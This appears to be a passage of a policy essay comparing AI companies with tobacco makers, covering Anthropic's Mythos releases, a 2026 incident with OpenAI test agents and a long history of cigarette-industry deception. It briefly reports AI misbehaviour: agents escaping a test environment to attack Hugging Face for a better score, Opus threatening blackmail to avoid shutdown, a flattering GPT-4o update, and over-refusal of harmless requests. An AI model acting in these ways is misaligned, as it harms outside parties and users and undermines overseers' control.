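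Anthropic gave away part of this access and sold the rest. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It set the price at $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million returned. The company gave up general sales of the model but could still earn money from it.

#### What Anthropic may have gained

A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Within days of the decision, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that it could benefit Anthropic in the long run. The company was worth about $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to sell shares. The programme also gave access to the model to some of the world's largest technology companies and a big bank, all of which could become larger customers.

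Marcus is sceptical. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he observes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warning, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. The sequence is correct, but it doesn't show that the warning raised the valuation. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast in those months, which would have raised its value anyway, and nobody can say what the company would have been worth if it had released the model in April. A lack of computing power to serve everyone could also explain the narrow release, though an employee has publicly denied that this influenced the decision.

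Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the general release came on 9 June. Anthropic gave the public a restricted version, Fable 5, and its partners Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Its restraint therefore amounted to a delay of about two months and a more limited product for the public. Both had a commercial cost, but a much smaller one than never selling the capability.

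Somebody soon found a way around some of the safeguards, and the US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. This argument from marginal risk is fairly strong for that technique. It would not have covered a technique that unlocked everything the model could do, but Anthropic said there was no evidence of one.

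#### When safety and profit agree

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in their safety reasons, and that decisions made for those reasons keep benefiting the business. When Fable 5 came out, for example, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to catch misuse and would not train on it. Stratechery points out that such data would also be very valuable for improving the model.

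Another measure limited Fable's usefulness to people building competing AI models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack proper safeguards. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and originally planned to apply it without telling users. It later changed this so that Fable openly passed such requests to an older model. A firm might have adopted this measure solely for safety or solely to weaken its competitors.

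A company's priorities are easier to judge from decisions where safety and profit conflict. By early September, customers were complaining that the new models refused too many requests, and Anthropic was trying to relax some of its original safeguards in response, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It had also introduced a way to monitor business use without storing the data. The commercial pressure in this case is documented, unlike any pressure behind the April decision. Refusing a harmless request protects nobody, so whether the public is worse off depends on how many dangerous requests the relaxed safeguards also let through.

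### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In the fourth case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the harm came before any release, while OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

OpenAI decided to run the test with the containment it had. The test had indirect commercial value, because a company has to measure what a model can do before it can sell it with confidence, and more capable agents are worth more. But tests of hacking ability also serve safety, because they can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it. A company that ran no such tests would have avoided this incident but might have released something worse.

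Before the test, OpenAI had reason to think that its agents might be able to break into computers, since the test measured that ability. That doesn't mean it knew they could escape from this environment or would attack an outside company to get a better score. Overconfidence explains the episode at least as well as greed does. Engineers who have built a closed environment may trust it too much, particularly when earlier, weaker agents have stayed inside. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, because stronger isolation takes time and skilled staff that a company in a race would rather use elsewhere. But this is an inference from the general theory, and no leaked memo or former employee has confirmed it.

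The following month, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra. This was a real concession, but it came after outsiders had already been harmed. The worked example of a $2 billion release leaves out this kind of harm because it includes only costs that arise once the product goes on sale. Even if a company decided never to release a dangerous model, building and testing it could still put everyone else at risk.

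### Why these cases cannot show how often profit wins

The public knows about these cases because OpenAI's update reached hundreds of millions of people, Grok posted its images in public, Anthropic announced its decision, and the July attack hit another company. When a manager cancels a dangerous feature, there are no victims and usually no announcement.

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies make 100 decisions about risky capabilities, releasing 20 and holding back 80. Half of the releases visibly cause harm, but only 4 of the decisions to hold back become known. Outsiders then see 14 cases, and 10 of them, or 71%, are harmful releases. They might conclude that companies usually put profit ahead of safety, although the companies held back four times out of five.

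In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) added that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly. Outsiders normally don't learn of such decisions, since a company can make them without publishing a report. Even a publicly known decision does not prove caution, because a company may shelve a model that costs too much to run or is about to be replaced by a better one.

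The known cases can also understate how often companies put profit ahead of safety. Releases whose harm is slow, widespread or hard to trace may never become public cases either, and companies have good reason to publicise restraint when it makes them look responsible. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than it is among the known cases.

Hindsight also makes these decisions harder to judge, because an earlier doubt looks like a clear warning after a failure. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and expert testers may have found some of the harmless ones slightly off too. Judging whether the company was wrong to overrule its testers in April 2025, or just unlucky, requires knowing how often they had doubted updates that turned out to be harmless.

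Better evidence would have to come from records that companies make before they know how a launch will turn out, covering delayed and cancelled launches as well as approved ones. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, which should produce some records of this kind, but it did not promise to share them outside the company.

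## How tobacco companies kept selling and what changed their conduct

Lawsuits forced US cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Historians can use them to compare what executives knew with what they told the public at the time, and to see how the companies responded to sixty years of attempts to change their behaviour.

### The evidence in the early 1950s

Lung cancer was very rare in 1900. US consumption was about 49 cigarettes per person that year, more than 1,300 in 1930 and over 3,000 in 1950, according to *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's testimony in a later federal case. Deaths from lung cancer then rose, from an estimated 4,000 in 1935 to almost three times as many a decade later. The parallel rise was weak evidence that smoking caused the disease, and some doctors suspected that cars, asphalt or just better diagnosis explained the increase.

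Stronger evidence came in 1950, when Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham compared the smoking histories of 684 lung cancer patients in the United States with those of people who did not have the disease. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill did the same in Britain with almost 650 patients. Both studies found a strong link between smoking and the disease. Because people who know they are ill may remember their habits differently, researchers next asked healthy people how much they smoked and then waited to see who died. The historian Robert Proctor (2012) reports in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* that in 1954 Doll and Hill found that smoking 35 or more cigarettes a day multiplied the odds of dying from lung cancer by 40, and researchers working with the American Cancer Society considered the link proven "beyond a reasonable doubt".

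The public learned of the danger mostly from a 1953 experiment in which Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger produced tumours in mice by painting tar from cigarette smoke on the animals' shaved backs. *Life* gave the experiment several pages, and cigarette companies' share prices fell sharply.

### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the "Frank Statement"

On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in Manhattan to plan a response. They hired John Hill's public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, because research could also create doubt.

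The companies also agreed to stop competing on health, which they had done openly in advertisements for years. Old Gold promised "not a cough in a carload", and Camel boasted that more doctors smoked its brand than any other. Such claims could win customers from a rival, but they also reminded every smoker that there was something to worry about. *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, quotes a planning memo that recorded the agreement that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting its product was less risky than others. The companies still had an obvious incentive to break it. That same month, one company's research director exclaimed "What we could do to competition!" at the thought of being first with a cancer-free cigarette.

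The agreement weakened the commercial reward for a safer product, or at least for advertising one. However, the trial court concluded that the government had failed to prove the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to fund research by respected scientists. For more than forty years they maintained that the link with cancer was an open question. They could not have shown that cigarettes were safe, but this position only had to give smokers a reason to put off quitting. A senior Philip Morris executive later described the aim as giving smokers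 "a psychological crutch", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which quotes the trial court's findings.

### Research as a way to delay

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund scientists. Company lawyers directed some of the programmes and designed them to produce favourable results, which the companies then cited as independent. The Tobacco Institute spoke for the industry in public, and the companies paid more than $600 million to run it. When second-hand smoke became a concern, they founded the Center for Indoor Air Research and concealed their connection with it.

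Proctor describes a rare measurement of how well this persuasion worked. In 1973 the Tobacco Institute hired market researchers to test its film *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know*. The share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% before the screening to 57.1% immediately after it. The effect may have faded later, but the institute had evidence that its film made people less likely to believe something true. Doubt had also lasted among US doctors, who should have been hard to fool. In a 1960 American Cancer Society poll, only a third of them agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and almost half smoked.

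The companies also delayed regulators. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears", which held up the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke for two and a half years. In Britain, companies offered voluntary codes on marketing and labels. A 1989 planning document discussed in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* shows that the companies knew the codes were ineffective and promoted them to prevent binding rules and keep their access to ministers.

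### What the companies knew

The internal documents show how suspicion turned into knowledge:

- **1946.** Lorillard's research director wrote privately that there was "just enough evidence" to justify presuming that tobacco contributed to cancer in susceptible people.
- **1952.** Researchers at Brown & Williamson identified benzpyrene, which causes cancer, in cigarette smoke.
- **1953.** Claude Teague, at R.J. Reynolds, told senior managers that patient data were confirming the link and that animal experiments pointed to carcinogens in tobacco. The American Tobacco Company had secret animal tests done to find out whether the tobacco or the paper was to blame. It was the tobacco.
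- **1961.** The research director of Philip Morris reported carcinogens in "practically every class of compounds in cigarette smoke".

The 1946 memo could reflect honest uncertainty. Proctor concludes that by the mid-1950s industry insiders clearly knew their product was dangerous, so the later denials are much harder to excuse as mistakes.

The companies also knew about addiction. In 1953 one insider remarked how lucky it was for the companies that smokers had "a habit they can't break". The trial court later found that companies studied nicotine closely, designed cigarettes to deliver enough of it to create and sustain addiction, and publicly denied doing so. Addiction protected sales from bad news. *Some Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes a Surgeon General's report that more than two-thirds of American smokers want to quit, but most need several attempts.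 Nearly all of them started as adolescents.

Tobacco companies sold "light" and "low tar" cigarettes to keep worried smokers from quitting. Addicted smokers who get less nicotine from each puff tend to puff more often, inhale more deeply, cover the ventilation holes or smoke more cigarettes, so they take in about as much tar as before. The companies understood this by the early 1970s, earlier and better than public health officials did, but still sold these brands as less harmful.

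### About $10,000 of profit per death

Proctor estimated how much the companies earned for each life lost. About one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked, with a delay of around 25 years. The manufacturer makes roughly one cent of profit on each cigarette, so

1,000,000 cigarettes × $0.01 = $10,000 of profit per death.

Other estimates of profit per death are similar. The epidemiologist Richard Peto, quoted in Cancer Research UK's *Tripling tobacco taxes to prevent 200 million premature deaths* (2014), divided the industry's annual profit of $50 billion by the number of deaths from smoking and also got about $10,000. Vital Strategies' *New Tobacco Atlas Estimates U.S. $35 Billion Tobacco Industry Profits* put the figure for 2010 at almost $6,000. All of these estimates compare profits from one period with deaths from cigarettes sold decades earlier or later, so only their rough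 size matters.

Proctor infers that a human life is worth about $10,000 to a cigarette manufacturer. This goes a little too far, because the figure is an average profit, and a company that gave up a sale might only have lost the smoker to another brand without saving anyone. The calculation better shows how small the profit was compared with the harm. If a life is worth even $1 million, each cigarette does a dollar's worth of damage, a hundred times what its maker earns. Much of that damage falls on the smoker, who also gets something from smoking, so it is not all an externality. But a smoker who has been lied to about the risk, or who wants to stop and can't, has not simply accepted the damage.

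### The Surgeon General's report of 1964

In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men. Smokers in seven studies that followed people over time died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no increase. Those studies compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had no record of who smoked.

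Proctor calls the report a "scientific anticlimax" because the evidence had been conclusive since the 1950s, but it gave the finding the government's authority. Sales per adult peaked in 1963 and fell by about 3.5% in 1964, which suggests that official information changed some people's behaviour. Within two years, however, sales per adult had regained more than half of the loss. Total sales kept rising with the population until 1982, when Americans smoked about 630 billion cigarettes.

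### How warning labels came to protect sellers

Congress required a warning on every cigarette pack from 1966. Since no group of American smokers went without the warning, researchers cannot measure its effect by direct comparison. Sales per adult were slightly higher in 1966 than in 1964, which rules out a large immediate effect.

The law also benefited the companies. Congress's stated aims were to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules on labels and advertising, so the 1965 act prohibited anyone from requiring a different health statement on the pack. A 1969 act strengthened the warning and extended the companies' protection by barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes.

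Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three manufacturers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The jury found that one of them, Liggett, had failed to warn her properly before 1966 and had broken promises made in its advertising. It also found her 80% responsible for her own injuries, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for his losses from the broken promises.

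In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the justices had to decide whether the labelling acts blocked such claims. They held that the 1965 act did not, because it only stopped legislators and regulators from demanding other warnings. The 1969 act was different. Four justices reasoned that a damages award can amount to a "requirement", since it makes a company pay for not having done more. They went through the claims one by one:

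| Claim against a manufacturer | Result under the 1969 act |
|---|---|
| Its advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Blocked |
| Its advertising played down the danger and so cancelled out the label | Blocked |
| It broke an explicit promise about its product | Allowed |
| It lied about important facts, or hid them when it had a duty to reveal them by other means | Allowed |
| It conspired with other companies to deceive the public | Allowed |

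Three other justices would have allowed every claim and two would have blocked them all, so the middle position decided the case.

The labeling law blocked only some claims, but they were the easier ones to prove. A smoker claiming failure to warn had to show only that the company should have told people more. Fraud requires proof of deliberate deception, and Cipollone's jury had rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims. A printed warning also helps a company argue that the smoker knew the risk. A rule meant to inform buyers thus made it harder for some of them to sue, even though the companies knew much more than was printed on the label.

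The 1969 act also banned cigarette commercials from television and radio starting in 1971. Since 1967, stations that ran these commercials had been required to give airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette sales per adult had fallen. That requirement ended along with the commercials, and sales per adult rose for the next two years. The timing does not prove that the messages had reduced sales, but the ban does not seem to have hurt the companies much.

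### Taxes and prices

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount bought divided by the percentage change in price. The R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, cites an estimate of −0.45 for cigarettes among US adults. If the price rises by 10%, they buy 4.5% fewer cigarettes, and total spending rises by about 5% because the price rises by more than sales fall. A government can therefore collect more revenue by raising the tax, and manufacturers can pass much of a new cost on to smokers without losing most of their customers.

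Higher prices reduce cigarette sales partly because some people quit or never start, and partly because others smoke less. In a model by the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, a price rise that cuts total consumption by 4% cuts the smoking rate by 2% among all adults and by about 3.25% among people aged 18 to 24. The effect on young adults matters because so many smokers start young. Cigarette companies argued in public that higher prices would not reduce smoking, but according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, their internal documents show that they knew otherwise.

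The R Street Institute objects that cigarette sales in New York, Illinois and California, which have the highest cigarette taxes, have declined at a similar rate to sales elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tax that stays high should lower the level of smoking, but there is no reason to expect it to keep making smoking fall faster than in other states. It would be better to compare one state before and after it raises its tax with states that did not change theirs. Even then, sales figures overstate the effect on smoking if smokers drive across the border to buy cheaper cigarettes.

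### Smoke-free laws

Indoor smoking bans protect nonsmokers, so they are the remedy most directly aimed at an externality. They also make smoking inconvenient. In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz pooled 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that under a complete ban, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Employers whose staff were already quitting may have adopted bans sooner, so the bans may not have caused all of the difference.

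The benefit to bystanders shows up in blood tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The share of American non-smokers with detectable levels fell from almost nine in ten around 1990 to a quarter by 2014, though some of that drop came from there being fewer smokers rather than from the laws.

### The 1998 settlement

In the 1990s states began suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies had blamed Cipollone for choosing to smoke, but they could not use that defense against a state. Liggett broke with the other companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the state attorneys general. The Tobacco Institute's executives had long feared such a defection and had called it "of prime importance" that the industry keep a united front.

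In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the other four having already settled. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that, in amounts that depend on how many cigarettes they sell. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, accepted a ban on marketing to children, closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and put their litigation documents online.

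Smokers paid most of the cost of the settlement. The leading manufacturers immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, roughly a fifth of the price at the time. With a price elasticity of −0.45, that increase should reduce consumption by about 9%, and consumption fell by between 6% and 10% in 1999, depending on the estimate. At one death per million cigarettes, 45 cents a pack comes to $22,500 per death, more than twice the profit per death that Proctor calculated. The companies could afford to pay more than their whole profit margin because the money came from higher prices. States also passed laws requiring companies outside the settlement to set aside similar sums, so that they could not undercut those inside it.

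The settlement therefore worked much like a national cigarette tax, and it probably reduced smoking in the same way, by raising prices. It also gave the states an awkward interest in continued sales, since their income from the settlement falls when people quit. Its limits on the companies' conduct were less reliable. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the companies began evading some of the restrictions almost as soon as they signed.

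### The racketeering judgment of 2006

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime, arguing that they had run a joint scheme to defraud the public. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits, many of them the companies' own papers. The judge had already penalised Philip Morris because eleven of its senior executives had failed to preserve documents, according to a U.S. Department of Justice timeline. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, nicotine, light cigarettes, marketing to young people and second-hand smoke.

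The penalties were mild compared with the findings. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that this law did not allow the government to take away past profits. The trial judge ordered the companies to stop making false claims, drop terms such as "light" and "low tar", publish corrections and keep their documents open to the public. She refused to make them pay for a national programme to help people quit, or to appoint a monitor to investigate and restructure them. The Justice Department was "disappointed" with the remedies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Appeals and arguments over wording delayed the first corrections until 2017, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

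Nobody has a good measure of how the judgment affected smoking, which was already declining. The judgment made the record of the companies' deception much harder to dispute, but they kept what they had earned from it. A company concerned only with money would have learned that decades of deception can be profitable.

### How far researchers can explain the decline

In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked. The rate had fallen to 14% by 2017, according to Science 2.0's *Smoking Continues To Decline* (2019), and to 9.9% by 2024, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives a preliminary rate of 9.1% for 2025, with a margin of error from 8.6% to 9.7%.

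ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) lists the usual explanations for the decline in smoking: taxes and other price rises, smoking bans, public education, and changing attitudes toward smoking in public. Researchers can estimate the effect of price fairly well, because states raised their taxes at different times and by different amounts. But price can't explain the whole decline. If an elasticity of −0.45 applied in full to the smoking rate, cigarettes would have to be about 30 times as expensive, after inflation, for the rate to fall from 42.4% to 9.1%. Real prices have risen far less than that.

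The rest is much harder to attribute to particular causes. The 1964 report and the warning labels reached the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Attitudes and laws also influence each other, since voters who dislike smoke elect people who restrict it, and restrictions then make smoking less normal. E-cigarettes complicate the recent figures. The smoking rate fell by a relative 2% or so each year between 1965 and 2017 and by about 5% a year after that, while vaping was spreading. Some smokers certainly switched, but the national totals can't show how many of them would have quit anyway.

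Proctor also warns against treating the tobacco problem as solved. Annual cigarette consumption in China more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2010, to over 2 trillion. Smoking killed 100 million people in the 20th century, and he expects it to kill several times as many in the 21st.

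## How well the comparison with tobacco fits AI

People usually compare AI companies with cigarette makers to predict how the AI companies will behave or to justify a law restraining them. The comparison may support one conclusion but not another, because AI companies could hide the same kinds of things as cigarette makers while selling a different kind of product.

### Who draws the comparison

In an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that AI companies could end up like cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. He was explaining why Anthropic publicises what goes wrong with its models. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* notes that some people in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's business.

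The other prominent version comes from a working group that advised California's governor. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use tobacco to show what can happen when a company knows more about its product's dangers than anyone else. They conclude that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because a company can still distort the evidence unless someone independent checks its claims. They state that they are not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives or will follow the same path.

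Both versions of the comparison concern information, and neither implies that AI is as deadly as cigarettes or that the world would be better off without it. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) extends the comparison to the courts, where chatbot makers now face lawsuits too.

### What the companies know, and how certain it is

By the mid-1950s cigarette makers knew that ordinary use of their product was killing people. AI executives have openly discussed a far worse outcome, but only as a possibility. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives several examples. In 2023 Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Both signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Häggström concludes that these leaders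 cannot claim to be unaware of the risk.

AI companies can still plead uncertainty about extinction. Researchers could count lung cancer deaths among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can count past extinctions, so Amodei's estimated range for the risk is a personal judgement. The comparison with tobacco fits much better for harm that has already happened. For example, xAI's safety staff had warned management before the company put Grok's image editor into X.

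Tobacco companies kept asking for more research long after the evidence was conclusive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. This resembles the tobacco companies' argument, but Amodei also asked for limited rules in the meantime, and by September he was telling CBS that "we need to slow down". Asking for more evidence is reasonable when the evidence is missing and the person asking is prepared to act on it.

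The tobacco companies used doubt to deny a danger, whereas Häggström describes how OpenAI acknowledged one and released GPT-4 without resolving the doubt. In its 2023 report on the model, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that these risks needed further research. Häggström compares the release with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists thought a nuclear test very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but could not rule it out.

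### Concealment and control of research

AI companies publish findings that cigarette makers would have kept secret. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that versions of its Opus model had threatened in tests to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). OpenAI has explained how an update that made its model flatter users got past its testers.

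There is also evidence that AI companies disclose little about their models and the risks. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei claimed that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He benefits from presenting Anthropic as the honest exception, but he also has firsthand knowledge of the industry as a former vice president of research at OpenAI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of openness in which major developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects after release. A low score could mean that a company is hiding a danger, protecting a trade secret or failing to investigate.

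Outside experts do not always get early access to new AI models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* repeats a Financial Times report that the UK's AI Security Institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although a government spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

No known internal documents from AI companies show deliberate deception comparable to that of the tobacco companies. This is only weak reassurance, because the tobacco companies' documents stayed secret for about forty years.

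The two industries also use research differently. Tobacco companies paid outside scientists to make a settled question seem open. AI developers do much of the research themselves, and Anthropic had about 60 teams studying threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025, according to CBS News. Critics often accuse them of exaggerating the danger. When Anthropic said it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of "dubious studies" whose supporters, he said, wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so it had a stake in the argument.

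Like the tobacco companies, AI developers have control over evidence about their own products. They decide which internal tests to run and which results to publish, and outsiders without the same access to the model can't fully check their work.

### The claim that AI companies advertise distant dangers

Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. Cigarette executives responded to evidence of present harm by asking for more evidence, whereas AI executives, he says, talk about future catastrophes so that present harms seem small and only the companies seem able to control their creations. He points out that even the nuclear power industry always played down its risks.

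Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He adds that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the act.

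Simple alarm at ChatGPT, which had appeared in November 2022, would also explain this sequence. The underlying worry is much older than the companies. Häggström traces the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to 1965. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in secret, and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked.

Some companies' political activity also doesn't fit the theory well. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safety rules, according to Rogelberg. LeCun suspected Anthropic of wanting more regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks the industry is avoiding it. They could both be right about different rules, but if every position a company takes on regulation counts as evidence of bad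 faith, the accusation cannot be tested.

Kayser-Bril's argument is stronger as a warning against giving companies too much credit for candour, since a company can be open about one harm while playing down another. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complains that Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud, and hackers recently used it to steal Mexican government data. Kayser-Bril also notes that experts for Meta and YouTube were still using the old tobacco argument in court in 2026, when they said there was too little evidence that the companies' platforms are addictive.

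A general warning can protect the company that gives it. Labels on cigarette packs helped manufacturers argue that smokers had known the risk. Parents need to know how a chatbot might affect a lonely teenager, and they cannot learn that from a developer's warning about the end of civilisation. The leading AI companies have been unusually frank about the risk of human extinction, but this is no evidence that they are equally frank about flattery, emotional dependence or fraud.

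A company's motive for giving a warning does not settle whether the warning is true. In September 2026, after Anthropic employees had spoken publicly about extinction, the former British minister Darren Jones wrote that some people expected the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype" before a share sale. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his conclusion that governments must step in "either way". That goes too far, because the superintelligence treaty he wants would have little purpose if the danger were only hype.

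### Dependence and benefits

Nicotine addiction has no close equivalent in most of Anthropic's business. About 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, and a business that cancels a coding agent loses a useful tool but has no addiction to overcome. The comparison fits better for products that companies design to hold people's attention, such as Grok's jealous companion character.

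Companies' dependence on AI may matter more in the long run than any craving for it. By late 2025 Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code. If many companies came to rely on a model in this way and it turned out to be dangerous, withdrawing it would be very expensive, and those companies would have a reason to resist.

AI also offers much larger benefits than cigarettes do. A government can reasonably want nobody to smoke, but few people want the same for AI. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in AI, hopes it could compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years and cure most cancers. Some benefits already exist, such as the thousands of security flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview.

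AI's benefits are also hard to separate from its dangers. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS that the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help develop vaccines. In this respect, AI is more like over-the-counter medicine, another of Bommasani and colleagues' examples. Such medicines do a great deal of good and some harm, and their makers have to meet quality standards and give accurate warnings.

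### People who never agreed to the risk

AI is harder to defend than tobacco in one respect, because people have less choice about whether it affects them. Deception, youth and addiction made smoking far from a free choice, but a person could still refuse the first cigarette. A non-smoker could often leave a smoky room, though a child at home or a waiter at work could not. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, people can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

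Häggström compares Altman's decision in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5 to a choice made in a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but Häggström thought it might also endanger eight billion people instead of four. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked almost nobody whether to go ahead.

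Häggström accepts that nobody could get everyone's consent. Giving each affected person a veto would stop almost all large projects, but without a veto, people would not have given informed consent in the medical sense. He therefore wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he thinks none of these conditions is met at present. Amodei has conceded part of the point. When Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

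A small enough risk might be acceptable without consent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which is below one half after 35 releases. A limit on this risk would have to cover all developers' releases together, so no company could apply it alone.

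Häggström's argument is weaker when applied to a single model. He judges the current level of risk to be well into double digits, but he gives no figure for GPT-5, which came out without causing a catastrophe. That outcome does not show that releasing GPT-5 was wise, but the public's complaint about being put at risk depends on how likely a catastrophe was.

Delay also harms people who have not consented to it, such as patients who might have benefited from a cure that AI helped to find. The objection still holds, because delay leaves those patients with the illness they already have, while a catastrophe would kill people who were in no danger before.

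Unlike cigarette makers, who could choose not to smoke, AI executives can't escape a catastrophe that kills everyone, so greed alone is a poor explanation for why they take the risk. Häggström suggests that they are also motivated by the beliefs that someone else would build the technology anyway, that their own company should build it first for humanity's sake, and that they can make it safe in time. He adds that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it.

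### Whether the harm can be undone

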